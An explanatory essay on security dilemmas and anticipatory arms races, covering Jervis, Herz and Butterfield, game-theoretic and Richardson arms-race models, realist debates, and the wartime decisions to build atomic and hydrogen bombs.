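# Nuclear security dilemmas and anticipatory arms races: how fear of a rival's future capability drives states to act

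## Basic concepts: anarchy, uncertain intentions and nuclear deterrence

An anticipatory arms race is a competition in which governments build weapons against what a rival might be able to do later, regardless of what it can do now. The American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb is a clear example. In the winter of 1949–50, the Soviet Union had carried out one atomic test, no country had a hydrogen bomb, and American scientists did not yet have a workable design for one. Officials in Washington still argued over whether to start a crash programme. Opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough that even a Soviet lead would not endanger the country. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis quotes the supporters' reply that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". President Truman ordered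 the work to go ahead in January 1950.

Scholars of international relations have studied this kind of fear since about that time, mostly in relation to nuclear weapons. Much of the recent argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

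### Anarchy and uncertain intentions

In international relations, anarchy means that no authority above states can make and enforce laws for them. The term doesn't imply disorder, as it does in everyday speech. A government under attack can appeal to the United Nations or to its allies, but it has no police to call. Jervis points out that, as a result, a cooperative policy that brings large gains if others cooperate may bring disaster if they don't. Governments that would all be content to leave things as they are can therefore end up worse off than they needed to be.

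How much a government needs to arm depends on what its neighbours intend, but intentions are harder to observe than weapons. Satellites photograph missile silos and shipyards, inspectors measure uranium, and analysts who miscount can often correct themselves later. Intentions are known only to a few people, who may have good reason to conceal them. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, trace the uncertainty to two sources. The first is that weapons are ambiguous, since even a shield can help its owner attack if he also has a sword. The second is that leaders can never fully know what their counterparts abroad are thinking, especially when those counterparts keep secrets and sometimes deceive.

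Even if a government correctly judges that its rival is peaceful, the rival's intentions may change. As Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind themselves, let alone their successors, to a policy. A missile submarine that enters service this year may still be at sea in thirty years, so planners assessing the threat it poses have to guess at the aims of leaders who have not yet taken office. Booth and Wheeler describe how a state can therefore believe that its rival has nothing to fear from it, yet worry that the rival's motives, even if peaceful now, might change. They cite the political scientist Barry Posen's claim that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible".

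If states took that advice literally, Belgium would prepare for a French nuclear attack. Booth and Wheeler themselves compare uncertainty to a house with many rooms, some much safer than others. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and anarchy, have long disagreed about how far a state can move to a safer room. According to *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, "offensive" realists hold that states cannot know one another's motives, while "defensive" realists think a state can reveal its motives by changing its military posture.

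### Herz and Butterfield on the security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live side by side with no higher authority. Each fears that another will attack, dominate or annihilate it, so it gathers power to escape the power of the rest. This makes the others feel less secure, and they prepare for the worst. None ever feels entirely safe, so they all keep gathering power. A spiral is a series of such responses in which each side reads the other's defensive steps as hostile.

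In Herz's account, the security dilemma can arise even if everyone wants only safety. It does not depend on nuclear weapons, which Herz regarded as the extreme form of a very old problem. Booth and Wheeler find the problem in Thucydides, the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta.

The English historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea by another route, first in a lecture published as *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950) and then in the 1951 book *History and Human Relations*. Butterfield observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while historians looking back long afterwards often find that each side was half right and that both were caught in a predicament that set them at cross-purposes. He called this condition "Hobbesian fear", after the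 philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Each side knows that its own intentions are peaceful but cannot fully grasp the other's fear of those intentions, so it mistakes the other's precautions for malice.

Butterfield and Herz disagreed about whether leaders could overcome their mutual suspicion. Butterfield saw no prospect of this, but Herz thought that adversaries could come to see each other's apparently hostile behaviour as a defensive response to their own. *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008) traces this difference through Herz's later thinking about the nuclear age.

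Butterfield's version also drew the objection that some rivals really are dangerous. The reviewer in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* felt that Butterfield carried "Christian charity almost to excess", since the power of bad men is never negligible. The realist Hans Morgenthau was even more pessimistic. QOSHE's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026) reads Morgenthau's view as implying that better knowledge of an adversary would make little difference, because people follow interest and emotion even when they know better.

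In the mid-1930s, Booth and Wheeler recall, the British government was unsure what Germany's new Nazi regime wanted. It could confront German rearmament and perhaps inflame German nationalism, or accept it and risk letting Germany gain an advantage. The suspicious interpretation proved correct. Fear of a rival's future strength can be a mistake that creates an enemy or a correct forecast, and the government that has to choose often cannot tell which.

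### Arming early, preventive attack and preemptive attack

A government that fears a rival's future capability can arm early, by starting a weapons programme or enlarging its forces before the rival acquires that capability. The American atomic bomb project grew out of a wartime fear that Germany would build a bomb. To arm early, leaders need only think that the rival might succeed and that they could not tolerate facing it without a comparable capability, even if they do not expect war. Because a new weapon can take years to develop, a government that waits for proof may start too late.

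A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, at a time when nobody expects the rival to attack soon. For example, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapon. The attacker expects its position to weaken relative to its rival's over the next five or ten years, and believes a fight or a raid now is better. Leaders can believe this even about a rival with no plans to attack anyone, so a state has some reason to worry about its neighbours merely because it is growing stronger.

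The fear behind a preemptive attack is much more immediate. Leaders see war as more or less inevitable. They believe that the rival is about to strike, perhaps within days or hours, and that they will suffer less if they strike first. Textbooks often cite Israel's air attack on Egypt in June 1967, though historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. Politicians blur the distinction between "preemptive" and "preventive". The Bush administration used the language of preemption to argue for invading Iraq in 2003, but Iraq was not about to strike, so the invasion was preventive in the sense used here.

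### First strikes, second strikes and mutual vulnerability

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate, and it depends far more on how many weapons would survive an attack than on how many a country had before it. A first strike is an attack that tries to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and a first strike destroys 90. If each of the remaining ten can reach a city, retaliation would be ruinous for the attacker. The country therefore has a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate with unacceptable damage. Nuclear states spend heavily to protect such forces by hiding missiles in submarines, burying them in hardened silos or moving them around on trucks.

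When both sides have such forces, they are mutually vulnerable, since each can destroy the other even after being struck first. The threat of retaliation gives both some safety and lets them wait to see what the other does. Jervis writes that states that a surprise attack cannot destroy "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace". Without that assurance, every alarming report in a crisis gives them a reason to strike first.

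Mutual vulnerability can also erode, and governments worry about this years in advance. Suppose the attacker in the example builds interceptors that can stop ten missiles. They would hardly matter against all 100 missiles, but would be enough to stop the ten that survived a first strike. According to Booth and Wheeler, Russian and Chinese planners have seen American plans for missile defence in roughly this way, as a shield that could one day accompany a disarming strike.

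### The prisoner's dilemma, the coordination game and chicken

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its simplest games leave out a great deal, and *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that two popular ones, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, are usually inadequate models of conflict under anarchy. They still help show exactly how two situations differ.

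Take two states, A and B. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back from a new weapon or race for it. In the tables below 4 marks the outcome a state likes best and 1 the outcome it likes least, with A's ranking first in each cell. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to race while the other holds back:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
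|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A races whatever it expects of B. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. Jervis notes that racing is the only rational choice if the game is played once, but not if it continues indefinitely. Each player can then make its own restraint depend on the other's.

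The coordination game, also called the stag hunt or trust dilemma, comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

| Coordination game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The coordination game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of the top two outcomes. In both games, holding back alone is the worst outcome and mutual racing is the next worst. But a state that is sure the other will hold back wants to race in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas in the coordination game it wants to hold back too.

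How sure does it have to be? Treat the ranks, for a moment, as actual amounts of benefit, and let *p* be the probability that B holds back. Then A can expect:

- from holding back, 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*)
- from racing, 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

Holding back has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above one half. If holding back alone would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to seven eighths. A still likes mutual restraint best, but it now needs to be nearly certain that B will hold back before it does the same. Jervis regards this fear of exploitation as the strongest force behind the security dilemma.

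A cannot see how B ranks the outcomes. Two states may both have the preferences of the coordination game while each suspects the other of having those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each then expects the other to race, so it races too. An outsider who saw only the weapons could not distinguish this race from a true prisoner's dilemma.

Governments do not always work out their own preferences. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, wrote that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it built alone and would be much worse off if Russia built alone. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before. Nicholson concluded that building was, on balance, the better choice. The memorandum never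 mentioned the outcome in which neither side built, so we cannot tell from it whether Britain faced a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game.

Chicken takes its name from the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses.

| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides, worse even than giving way. A state that is certain the other will race therefore prefers to hold back, unlike in the other two games. Each side also has a reason to appear unwilling to back down, or to commit itself first, so that the other gives way. The usual example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Washington and Moscow each hoped the other would back down over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The example is imperfect because both sides made concessions.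 The Soviet Union removed its missiles, and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

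## How states that want only security end up in an arms race

Jervis uses Austria and Britain after the Napoleonic Wars to show that the security dilemma is severe for some states and mild for others. Both lived under the same anarchy, but Austria had strong powers on its borders. If it waited for an aggressor to reveal its aims, it would already be in grave danger, so its foreign minister, Metternich, claimed a right to interfere in the politics of weaker neighbours. Britain, behind the Channel, could wait. In the 1978 article, Jervis traced much of the variation in severity to the offence-defence balance and to whether governments can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

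### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is whether available weapons and geography make it easier to attack or to defend. Jervis divides it into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow.

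The relative cost of attack and defense mostly affects arms races. If an attacker needs three soldiers to beat one defender, two countries with 100,000 soldiers each are both safe, and either could let the other's army grow to nearly 300,000 before responding. If attacking is easier, so that a defender needs three soldiers for every two attackers, a country facing an army of 100,000 needs 150,000 to be safe. Its rival then needs 225,000, which raises the first country's requirement to about 340,000. Even though neither wants the other's land, no pair of armies of any size would make both countries safe.

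Whether it is better to strike first or wait matters mostly in crises. Before 1914, Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded most European leaders that the next war would also be short and that the attacker would win it. They recruited allies in advance and reacted sharply to each other's defence budgets. Once war seemed likely, each side thought it could disrupt the other's mobilisation by moving first. When the war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the generals had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

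Because of that lesson, Britain and France expected the next war to favour the defence too, so they adopted a more relaxed military posture. That posture would have suited a Germany content with its borders, but Hitler's Germany looked for a way to avoid a stalemate and found one in its armoured offensives of 1940. In both periods, leaders acted on beliefs about the offence-defence balance that they had drawn from the previous war.

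### Telling offensive weapons from defensive ones

If a state can protect itself with weapons that are useless for attack, its neighbours have no reason to respond. By Jervis's test, a weapon is purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Fortresses come close to meeting this test, as did Russia's decision to build its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder to supply any army crossing the border, including Russia's own.

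Where governments can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they buy. They also get some warning of an attack, because an aggressor has to build offensive weapons first. An obvious treaty for them to sign is a ban on the weapons most useful for attacking.

Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought this hopeless, because whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". A good deal of evidence supports him. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its advancing troops. Even fortresses can help an aggressor. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister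 said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would realise that France could not come to their aid.

The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that even if the line was blurred, many cases fell clearly on one side or the other. Most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. The naval agreements of 1922 also had some success by relying on distance. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands apart from Hawaii. This left Japan's navy too small to win far from home and the American navy without the protected bases it needed to attack Japan.

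Jervis combined the two variables to describe four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Peaceful states have to behave like aggressors. Arms races are likely, and crises easily become wars. | The security dilemma remains, but states can often be safe at the same time. |
| **Governments can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful and get warning of attack, but aggression can succeed. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

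Europe before 1914 resembled the top left of the table. Jervis concedes, however, that the theory does not easily explain why the same powers had avoided war in several earlier crises. Most of history has been closer to the top right, because defending is usually easier than attacking, but the same armies can do both. The bottom right, the safest world, would have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if leaders had understood their weapons.

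### Why secure nuclear forces favour the defender

Jervis puts nuclear missiles on the right of the table if both sides have a second-strike capability, even though no country can stop a large attack.

If a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, the threat of retaliation has most of the effects of a strong defence. Both sides can have this second-strike capability at once, and neither then gains by striking first in a crisis. Security is also fairly cheap. When Jervis was writing, the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack on itself. If the Soviet Union spent heavily on missiles that might destroy American missiles in their silos, the United States could cancel the gain by spending much less to protect its missiles.

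The usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive" are reversed, however. Missile defences for cities count as offensive because they weaken the other side's retaliation. Jervis regarded land-based missiles as ambiguous, since they could retaliate against cities or strike first at the rival's silos. Submarine missiles were more clearly defensive, because those of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were of little use for finding other submarines. If both countries relied on them, each could build as many as it liked without giving the other a military reason to respond.

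The superpowers nevertheless went on adding strategic warheads into the 1980s. Jervis had anticipated two arguments for doing so. Allies and neutrals could judge a country's resolve by its number of missiles, and a side with more missiles might use a few at a time in a limited nuclear war. He replied that both arguments depended on what leaders believed, and that Washington could weaken them by insisting that superiority was meaningless and limited nuclear war was mad. That is reasonable advice, but it means the theory is better at showing how many weapons the superpowers needed than at explaining why they built more.

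### The spiral model and the deterrence model

A government that understands all this still has to decide how to treat a particular rival. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of how conflicts arise: the spiral model, in which the rival is afraid, and the deterrence model, in which it wants to expand and is watching for weakness.

| | The rival wants security | The rival wants to expand |
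|---|---|---|
| **Firmness** | It grows more afraid and arms further | It holds back |
| **Concessions** | Tension falls | It demands more |

The right policy towards a rival depends on whether it is insecure or greedy, meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) applies this distinction to American policy towards China and Russia. If they are greedy, the standard advice is to strengthen American military advantages and show resolve. If they are insecure, Washington has to consider that those same steps could make them more dangerous.

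Governments have made both mistakes. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation claiming the new NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Acheson assumed Moscow knew the treaty was defensive, so he would take any Soviet objection as evidence of bad intentions. Jervis treats this as a failure of empathy. Before the Second World War the British made the opposite mistake. Many believed that needless hostility had caused the First World War, and this awareness of the security dilemma made them worse at recognising Hitler as an aggressor. They were quick to see him as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances.

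Some rivals want both to expand and to be secure. Historians have long asked whether Germany went to war in 1914 to become a world power or to protect its position. Jervis thinks this question is partly misleading, because when attacking seems to have the advantage, war looks like the best way to achieve either goal.

How a rival responds to a threat may also depend on circumstances. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) analyses a bargaining game in which two sides may end up fighting. When fighting would do little harm and the first mover gains a great deal, toughness by one side makes the other tougher, as in a spiral. Otherwise, toughness makes the other side more inclined to give way, as in the game of chicken. On this account, a threat between two countries could backfire while their missiles are vulnerable but work once the missiles are secure.

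### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races with a pair of equations. Let *x* and *y* be the arms of two countries. In the symmetric case, where both countries respond in the same way, their arms change over time as follows:

- d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- d*y*/d*t* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

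The number *k* measures how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The number *a* measures how much expense slows a country's arming, an effect that grows with its own arsenal. The constant *g* covers grievances and ambitions, which would lead a country to arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

If both start with equal forces, *x* and *y* stay equal, and each equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *g* − (*a* − *k*)*x*. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at *x* = *g*/(*a* − *k*), as long as *a* is greater than *k*. With *g* and *a* both set to 1:

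| Reaction to the rival, *k* | Where each side's arms settle |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| more than 1 | nowhere; they grow without limit |

A fairly small increase in *k*, the strength of each country's reaction to the other, from 0.5 to 0.9 makes both arsenals five times as large. Above 1, every addition to one side's arms provokes a response that expense cannot hold back. Jervis's first variable, whether attack or defence is easier, helps explain what might raise or lower *k*. Responses shrink where defence is easy, because a country can restore its safety with a smaller addition than the one that alarmed it, but they don't shrink where attack is easy. Jervis is therefore unsurprised that Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well.

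The equations also show why a state's weapons are poor evidence of its motives. Arms settle at 10 when *g* = 1 and *k* = 0.9, and also when *g* = 5 and *k* = 0.5. In the first case most of the arming is a reaction to the other side, while in the second a much larger part comes from grievance or ambition.

The equations have a more serious limitation for anticipatory arms races. Each country reacts only to the arms its rival has now, without looking ahead or recognizing that the rival is reacting too. Richardson said that the equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". A crude way to add a forecast is to assume that each government arms against a force 50% larger than the one it currently sees, which multiplies *k* by 1.5. A race with *k* = 0.5 then settles at 4 instead of 2, with each government preparing for a rival with 6 while the rival stays at 4. A race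 with *k* = 0.7, which would have settled at about 3.3, never settles.

### How a small suspicion can spread

Leaders who stop to think may still end up in an arms race. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) consider two governments that decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get a payoff of 0. A government that builds incurs a cost, *c*, which may be political or moral as well as financial. If it builds alone, it also gains a small advantage, *μ*. A government that doesn't build while the other does suffers a large loss, *d*. Each government knows its own cost but not the other's.

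Let *p* be the probability that the rival builds. Building costs *c* and brings a gain of *μ* if the rival does not build, so its expected value is (1 − *p*)*μ* − *c*. Holding back brings a loss of *d* if the rival builds, so its expected value is −*pd*. A government therefore builds if *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*. Suppose *μ* is 1 and *d* is 100. A government with a cost of 10 would much prefer that nobody built, but it will build if it thinks the rival is more than about 9 per cent likely to do so.

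Almost all governments in the model have the preferences of the coordination game. The exceptions are a few whose costs are lower than *μ*, so that they build whatever they expect. An invented example shows how much damage these few can do. Each side thinks the other might be any of the following, and each knows that the other thinks so too:

| Share of possible governments | When they arm | Running total |
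|---|---|---|
| 5% | always | 5% |
| 10% | if they see at least a 5% risk that the rival arms | 15% |
| 20% | if they see at least a 15% risk | 35% |
| 65% | if they see at least a 35% risk | 100% |

Every government knows that there is at least a 5 per cent chance of facing one that always arms. That is enough for the next 10 per cent of governments to arm, which raises the risk to 15 per cent. At that risk another 20 per cent arm, which raises it to 35 per cent, and the rest arm too. Two governments from this last group therefore end up in an arms race, although both would have held back at a risk of 34 per cent. Each government can reason through these steps before either has built anything, so the model captures anticipation in a way that Richardson's does not.

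Small changes can stop the process. If the 20 per cent group would tolerate any risk below 20 per cent, the process halts at 15 per cent and the remaining 85 per cent can hold back. Even then, they would all arm if everyone expected everyone else to. Baliga and Sjöström give the general condition for the process to continue until every government arms as *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of governments whose cost is no higher than *c*. When *μ* is very small, a government with cost *c* arms at a risk of about *c*/*d*. The condition therefore means that, for any risk that would lead a government to arm, at least that share of governments would arm at that risk or a lower one. This holds if costs are spread evenly over their range, but fails if governments that arm easily are rare enough or if each side knows the other's costs fairly precisely. If one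 side's preferences are public knowledge, the process cannot start.

Probably no cabinet has reasoned through four rounds of this about a distribution that nobody has measured. The model is more useful as a warning against the common argument that two peaceful governments should be able to restrain themselves because a rival is very probably peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström proved that they may still fail to, however small the share of governments that always arm.

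They also found that talk can help, which is surprising because every government wants the other to disarm and so has a reason to sound friendly, whatever its own plans. In their solution, very tough governments, which intend to arm anyway, send a friendly message in the hope of facing an unarmed rival. Ordinary governments send the same message sincerely. Fairly tough governments, which care most about matching what the other side does, send a hostile message. After two hostile messages, both sides hold back because each knows that the other is not a very tough government. After one hostile and one friendly message, both arm. After two friendly messages, ordinary governments hold back and accept a small risk that the other side will arm. If very tough governments are rare enough, talk reduces the probability of an arms race from 100% to almost zero.

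Baliga and Sjöström give a historical example of each kind. They describe Britain as a sincere dove in 1912, when Churchill wanted a "naval holiday" in battleship building and Germany took a hawkish line. They class Hitler as an insincere dove, who later repudiated a 1935 agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. Their hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks. These cases illustrate the strategies but hardly test the model, and two of the three ended in an arms race.

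### Rational mistrust: Glaser and Kydd

The 2004 model is also relevant to whether spirals happen only when leaders make mistakes. Jervis had attributed spirals partly to leaders who did not understand the security dilemma. If so, leaders who understood it could avoid them.

Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, thought that Jervis had not adequately explained how rational states could spiral. Jervis had observed that governments often cannot infer motives from weapons and so tend to assume the worst. Glaser objected that this is illogical, because if a frightened state and a greedy one are equally likely to build a new missile, the missile provides no information about motive, and a rival government should think no worse of the state that built it. He also found a gap in the account of why arming backfires. If state A builds weapons and state B matches them, A is less safe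 than it was just after building, but that alone does not make A less safe than it was before building.

A change in beliefs can fill both gaps. The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out the mathematics in "Game Theory and the Spiral Model" (1997). Suppose, for example, that B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A is greedy. A greedy A would certainly build new missiles. An A that wants only security would build them only if it felt threatened, which B thinks is 50 per cent likely. If A builds the missiles, B should raise its estimate that A is greedy to 33 per cent, since 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33. A second build-up, as ambiguous as the first, would raise it to 50 per cent. B has reasoned correctly, but it is now much more afraid of a state that may want only security. Even if B then matches A missile for missile, A faces a more suspicious rival than it did at the start.

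The result depends on what B thinks A believes. If B were certain that A felt threatened, the missiles would not change its estimate of 20 per cent. If B were certain that A felt safe, the estimate would rise to 100 per cent, which is how Acheson reasoned about Soviet objections to NATO. Glaser argues that a rational spiral requires only that B think A might feel safe.

Kydd later built a general theory on this basis in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Trust can grow as well as decline, and Kydd is fairly optimistic about costly signals, which are acts that show benign intentions because a hostile state would give up too much by taking them.

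In *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), Glaser adds to Jervis's two variables. He argues that a state's best policy depends on its own motives, its power, the offence-defence balance, and what it knows about its rival's motives. He concludes that anarchy has no general tendency to produce competition. When defence is easy and the rival is probably not greedy, a purely self-interested state should choose restraint, because arming would make it less safe.

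### The realist objections

John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, rejects that conclusion. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he starts from premises that Jervis would largely accept. States live under anarchy, have some ability to hurt one another, cannot be certain of others' intentions, and want to survive. Mearsheimer infers that a great power should seek as much power as it can get and ideally dominate its region, because only a state far stronger than its neighbours can stop worrying about them. On this view, an arms race between states that want security results from both acting sensibly, rather than from accident or misunderstanding.

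Mearsheimer also doubts that defence usually wins. He counts 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, and the side that started the war won 39 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments tend to start the wars they expect to win. The figure is a poor guide to how the many attacks that leaders decided against would have gone.

The larger disagreement is about uncertainty. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argued in "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers" (2014) that great powers cannot be confident of one another's intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues disputed this in *Correspondence* (2015). Defensive realists do not need to show that certainty is possible, because a government that puts the chance of a greedy rival at 5 per cent should behave differently from one that puts it at 60 per cent. A policy of always assuming the worst ignores that difference and, as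 Glaser argued in 1997, leads to needlessly provocative policies. Even so, the example of spreading suspicion above began with a figure of 5 per cent, so a low estimate may not prevent a race.

Randall Schweller's "Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias" (1996) raised another objection. Schweller argued that if every state wanted only security, none would have anything to fear, and that states arm because some others really are predatory. States opposing a predator face a real threat, so they have no security dilemma. The 1930s fit this description better than they fit the spiral model.

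Glaser accepts that some states are greedy but denies that this removes the dilemma. A greedy state may also be insecure, so a build-up meant to deter it can frighten it and make it harder to deter. States also usually do not know whether a rival is greedy or only wants security. Glaser adds that facing a greedy rival gives expansion some value to a peaceful state, as a way of becoming safer, so its preferences shift from those of the coordination game to those of the prisoner's dilemma. Some of Glaser's colleagues in game theory disliked this formulation, because a player's payoffs are not supposed to change with the type of opponent. Their objection does not affect the practical point that two governments can look equally aggressive even though only one would remain so after the danger had passed.

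*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) presents a more recent challenge. It models states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attack and can take territory, but they also give a state more influence over whatever else it disputes with its rival. States can agree to limit this competition for influence, but only down to the level of arms that deters war. In this model, an arms race can start without any misunderstanding. If one state comes to value territory more, the other's arms level "tends to increase", according to a published correction to the article. The model thus explains the race by what states want, which theorists of the security dilemma had tried to set aside. Fearon had also argued in the 1990s that the frequency of war over long historical periods runs counter to the usual predictions about the offence-defence balance.

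This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks anarchy alone is enough to cause an arms race. It is less serious for versions of the theory that include uncertainty, since a rival can badly misjudge what a state wants. A desire for territory can also come from fear. Jervis notes that once Britain held India, it could not allow a hostile power to threaten South Africa or, later, Egypt. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so the General Staff found a new region to guard because it protected the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India.

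## Starting a weapons programme because a rival might: the atomic and hydrogen bombs

Richardson's equations and the models of mistrust deal with weapons that both sides already know how to build. A government considering an entirely new weapon can't be sure that it will work, and usually has no idea whether its rival has started work on one.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, reasoned their way through this problem in the spring of 1940. The case that Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, put to the British government had five steps:

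1. A bomb was possible. About a pound of uranium-235, the light form that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, would be enough for an explosion.
2. Germany could build one. The theoretical data were all in print, and Germany controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia.
3. Britain might not notice, because a plant for separating the uranium need not be large enough to attract attention.
4. Facing a German bomb without one would be intolerable. No shelter would protect many people, and the best reply was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb".
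5. Separating the uranium would take several months at the very least. If Britain waited to learn that Germany had the bomb, it would be too late, so it should start at once.

None of these steps required evidence that Germany had begun. Frisch and Peierls said they had no information that anyone else had thought of the idea, and that quite possibly nobody in Germany had. They saw this as a reason for secrecy, but it didn't change their case for starting. As in Baliga and Sjöström's model, even a small risk of a German bomb was enough reason to start, because being the only side without one could have meant losing the war.

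They badly underestimated both the amount of uranium a bomb needed and the size of the plant required to separate it. A British committee that checked the work the next year put the necessary uranium at 25 pounds, and the American separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were among the largest factories in the world. Both errors made a German bomb look quicker to build and easier to hide than it would have been.

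### The race against a German bomb

In the United States, Albert Einstein had signed a more tentative letter to President Roosevelt seven months earlier, at the urging of the physicist Leo Szilard and others. Einstein and Szilard (1939), in *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, called a bomb "conceivable" and thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft. They asked for a contact between the administration and the physicists, a supply of uranium ore and help with funds. Their only evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines and that the son of a senior German official, von Weizsäcker, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium. Roosevelt did not get the letter until October 1939, according to the Library of Congress (2020).

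American work stayed small for two years. In July 1941 the British MAUD committee reported that a bomb was feasible within two or three years. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, briefed Roosevelt on the findings that October, and Roosevelt told him to go ahead. The historian David Holloway describes this sequence in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). Roosevelt's approval led to the Manhattan Project, whose name advocates of a national AI effort now borrow.

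Germany had physicists working on uranium from 1939, so it was reasonable to suspect that it might build a bomb. But by the summer of 1942, the German effort was close to its peak. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what resources a bomb would need. Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the physicists were not serious. By one estimate that Holloway cites, the whole German project involved about 1,000 people. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 at its height.

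Historians still disagree about whether Heisenberg knew how to calculate the amount of uranium a bomb needed. The writer Thomas Powers believes he knew and hid it. Others think he never worked it out, either because he was careless with numbers or because he had no great wish to build a bomb. German leaders could have followed the same five steps as Frisch and Peierls, but they seem to have stopped at the first. They seem to have assumed that if a bomb was out of reach during the war, the Americans couldn't have one either. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima, which he heard in an English country house where his captors had hidden microphones.

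The Allies learned how far behind Germany was only when their troops reached German-held territory. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had sent a team called the Alsos mission into Europe to find out. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, went through papers left in Strasbourg by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the official's son whose post in Berlin had worried Einstein and Szilard. The papers convinced Goudsmit that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near making one.

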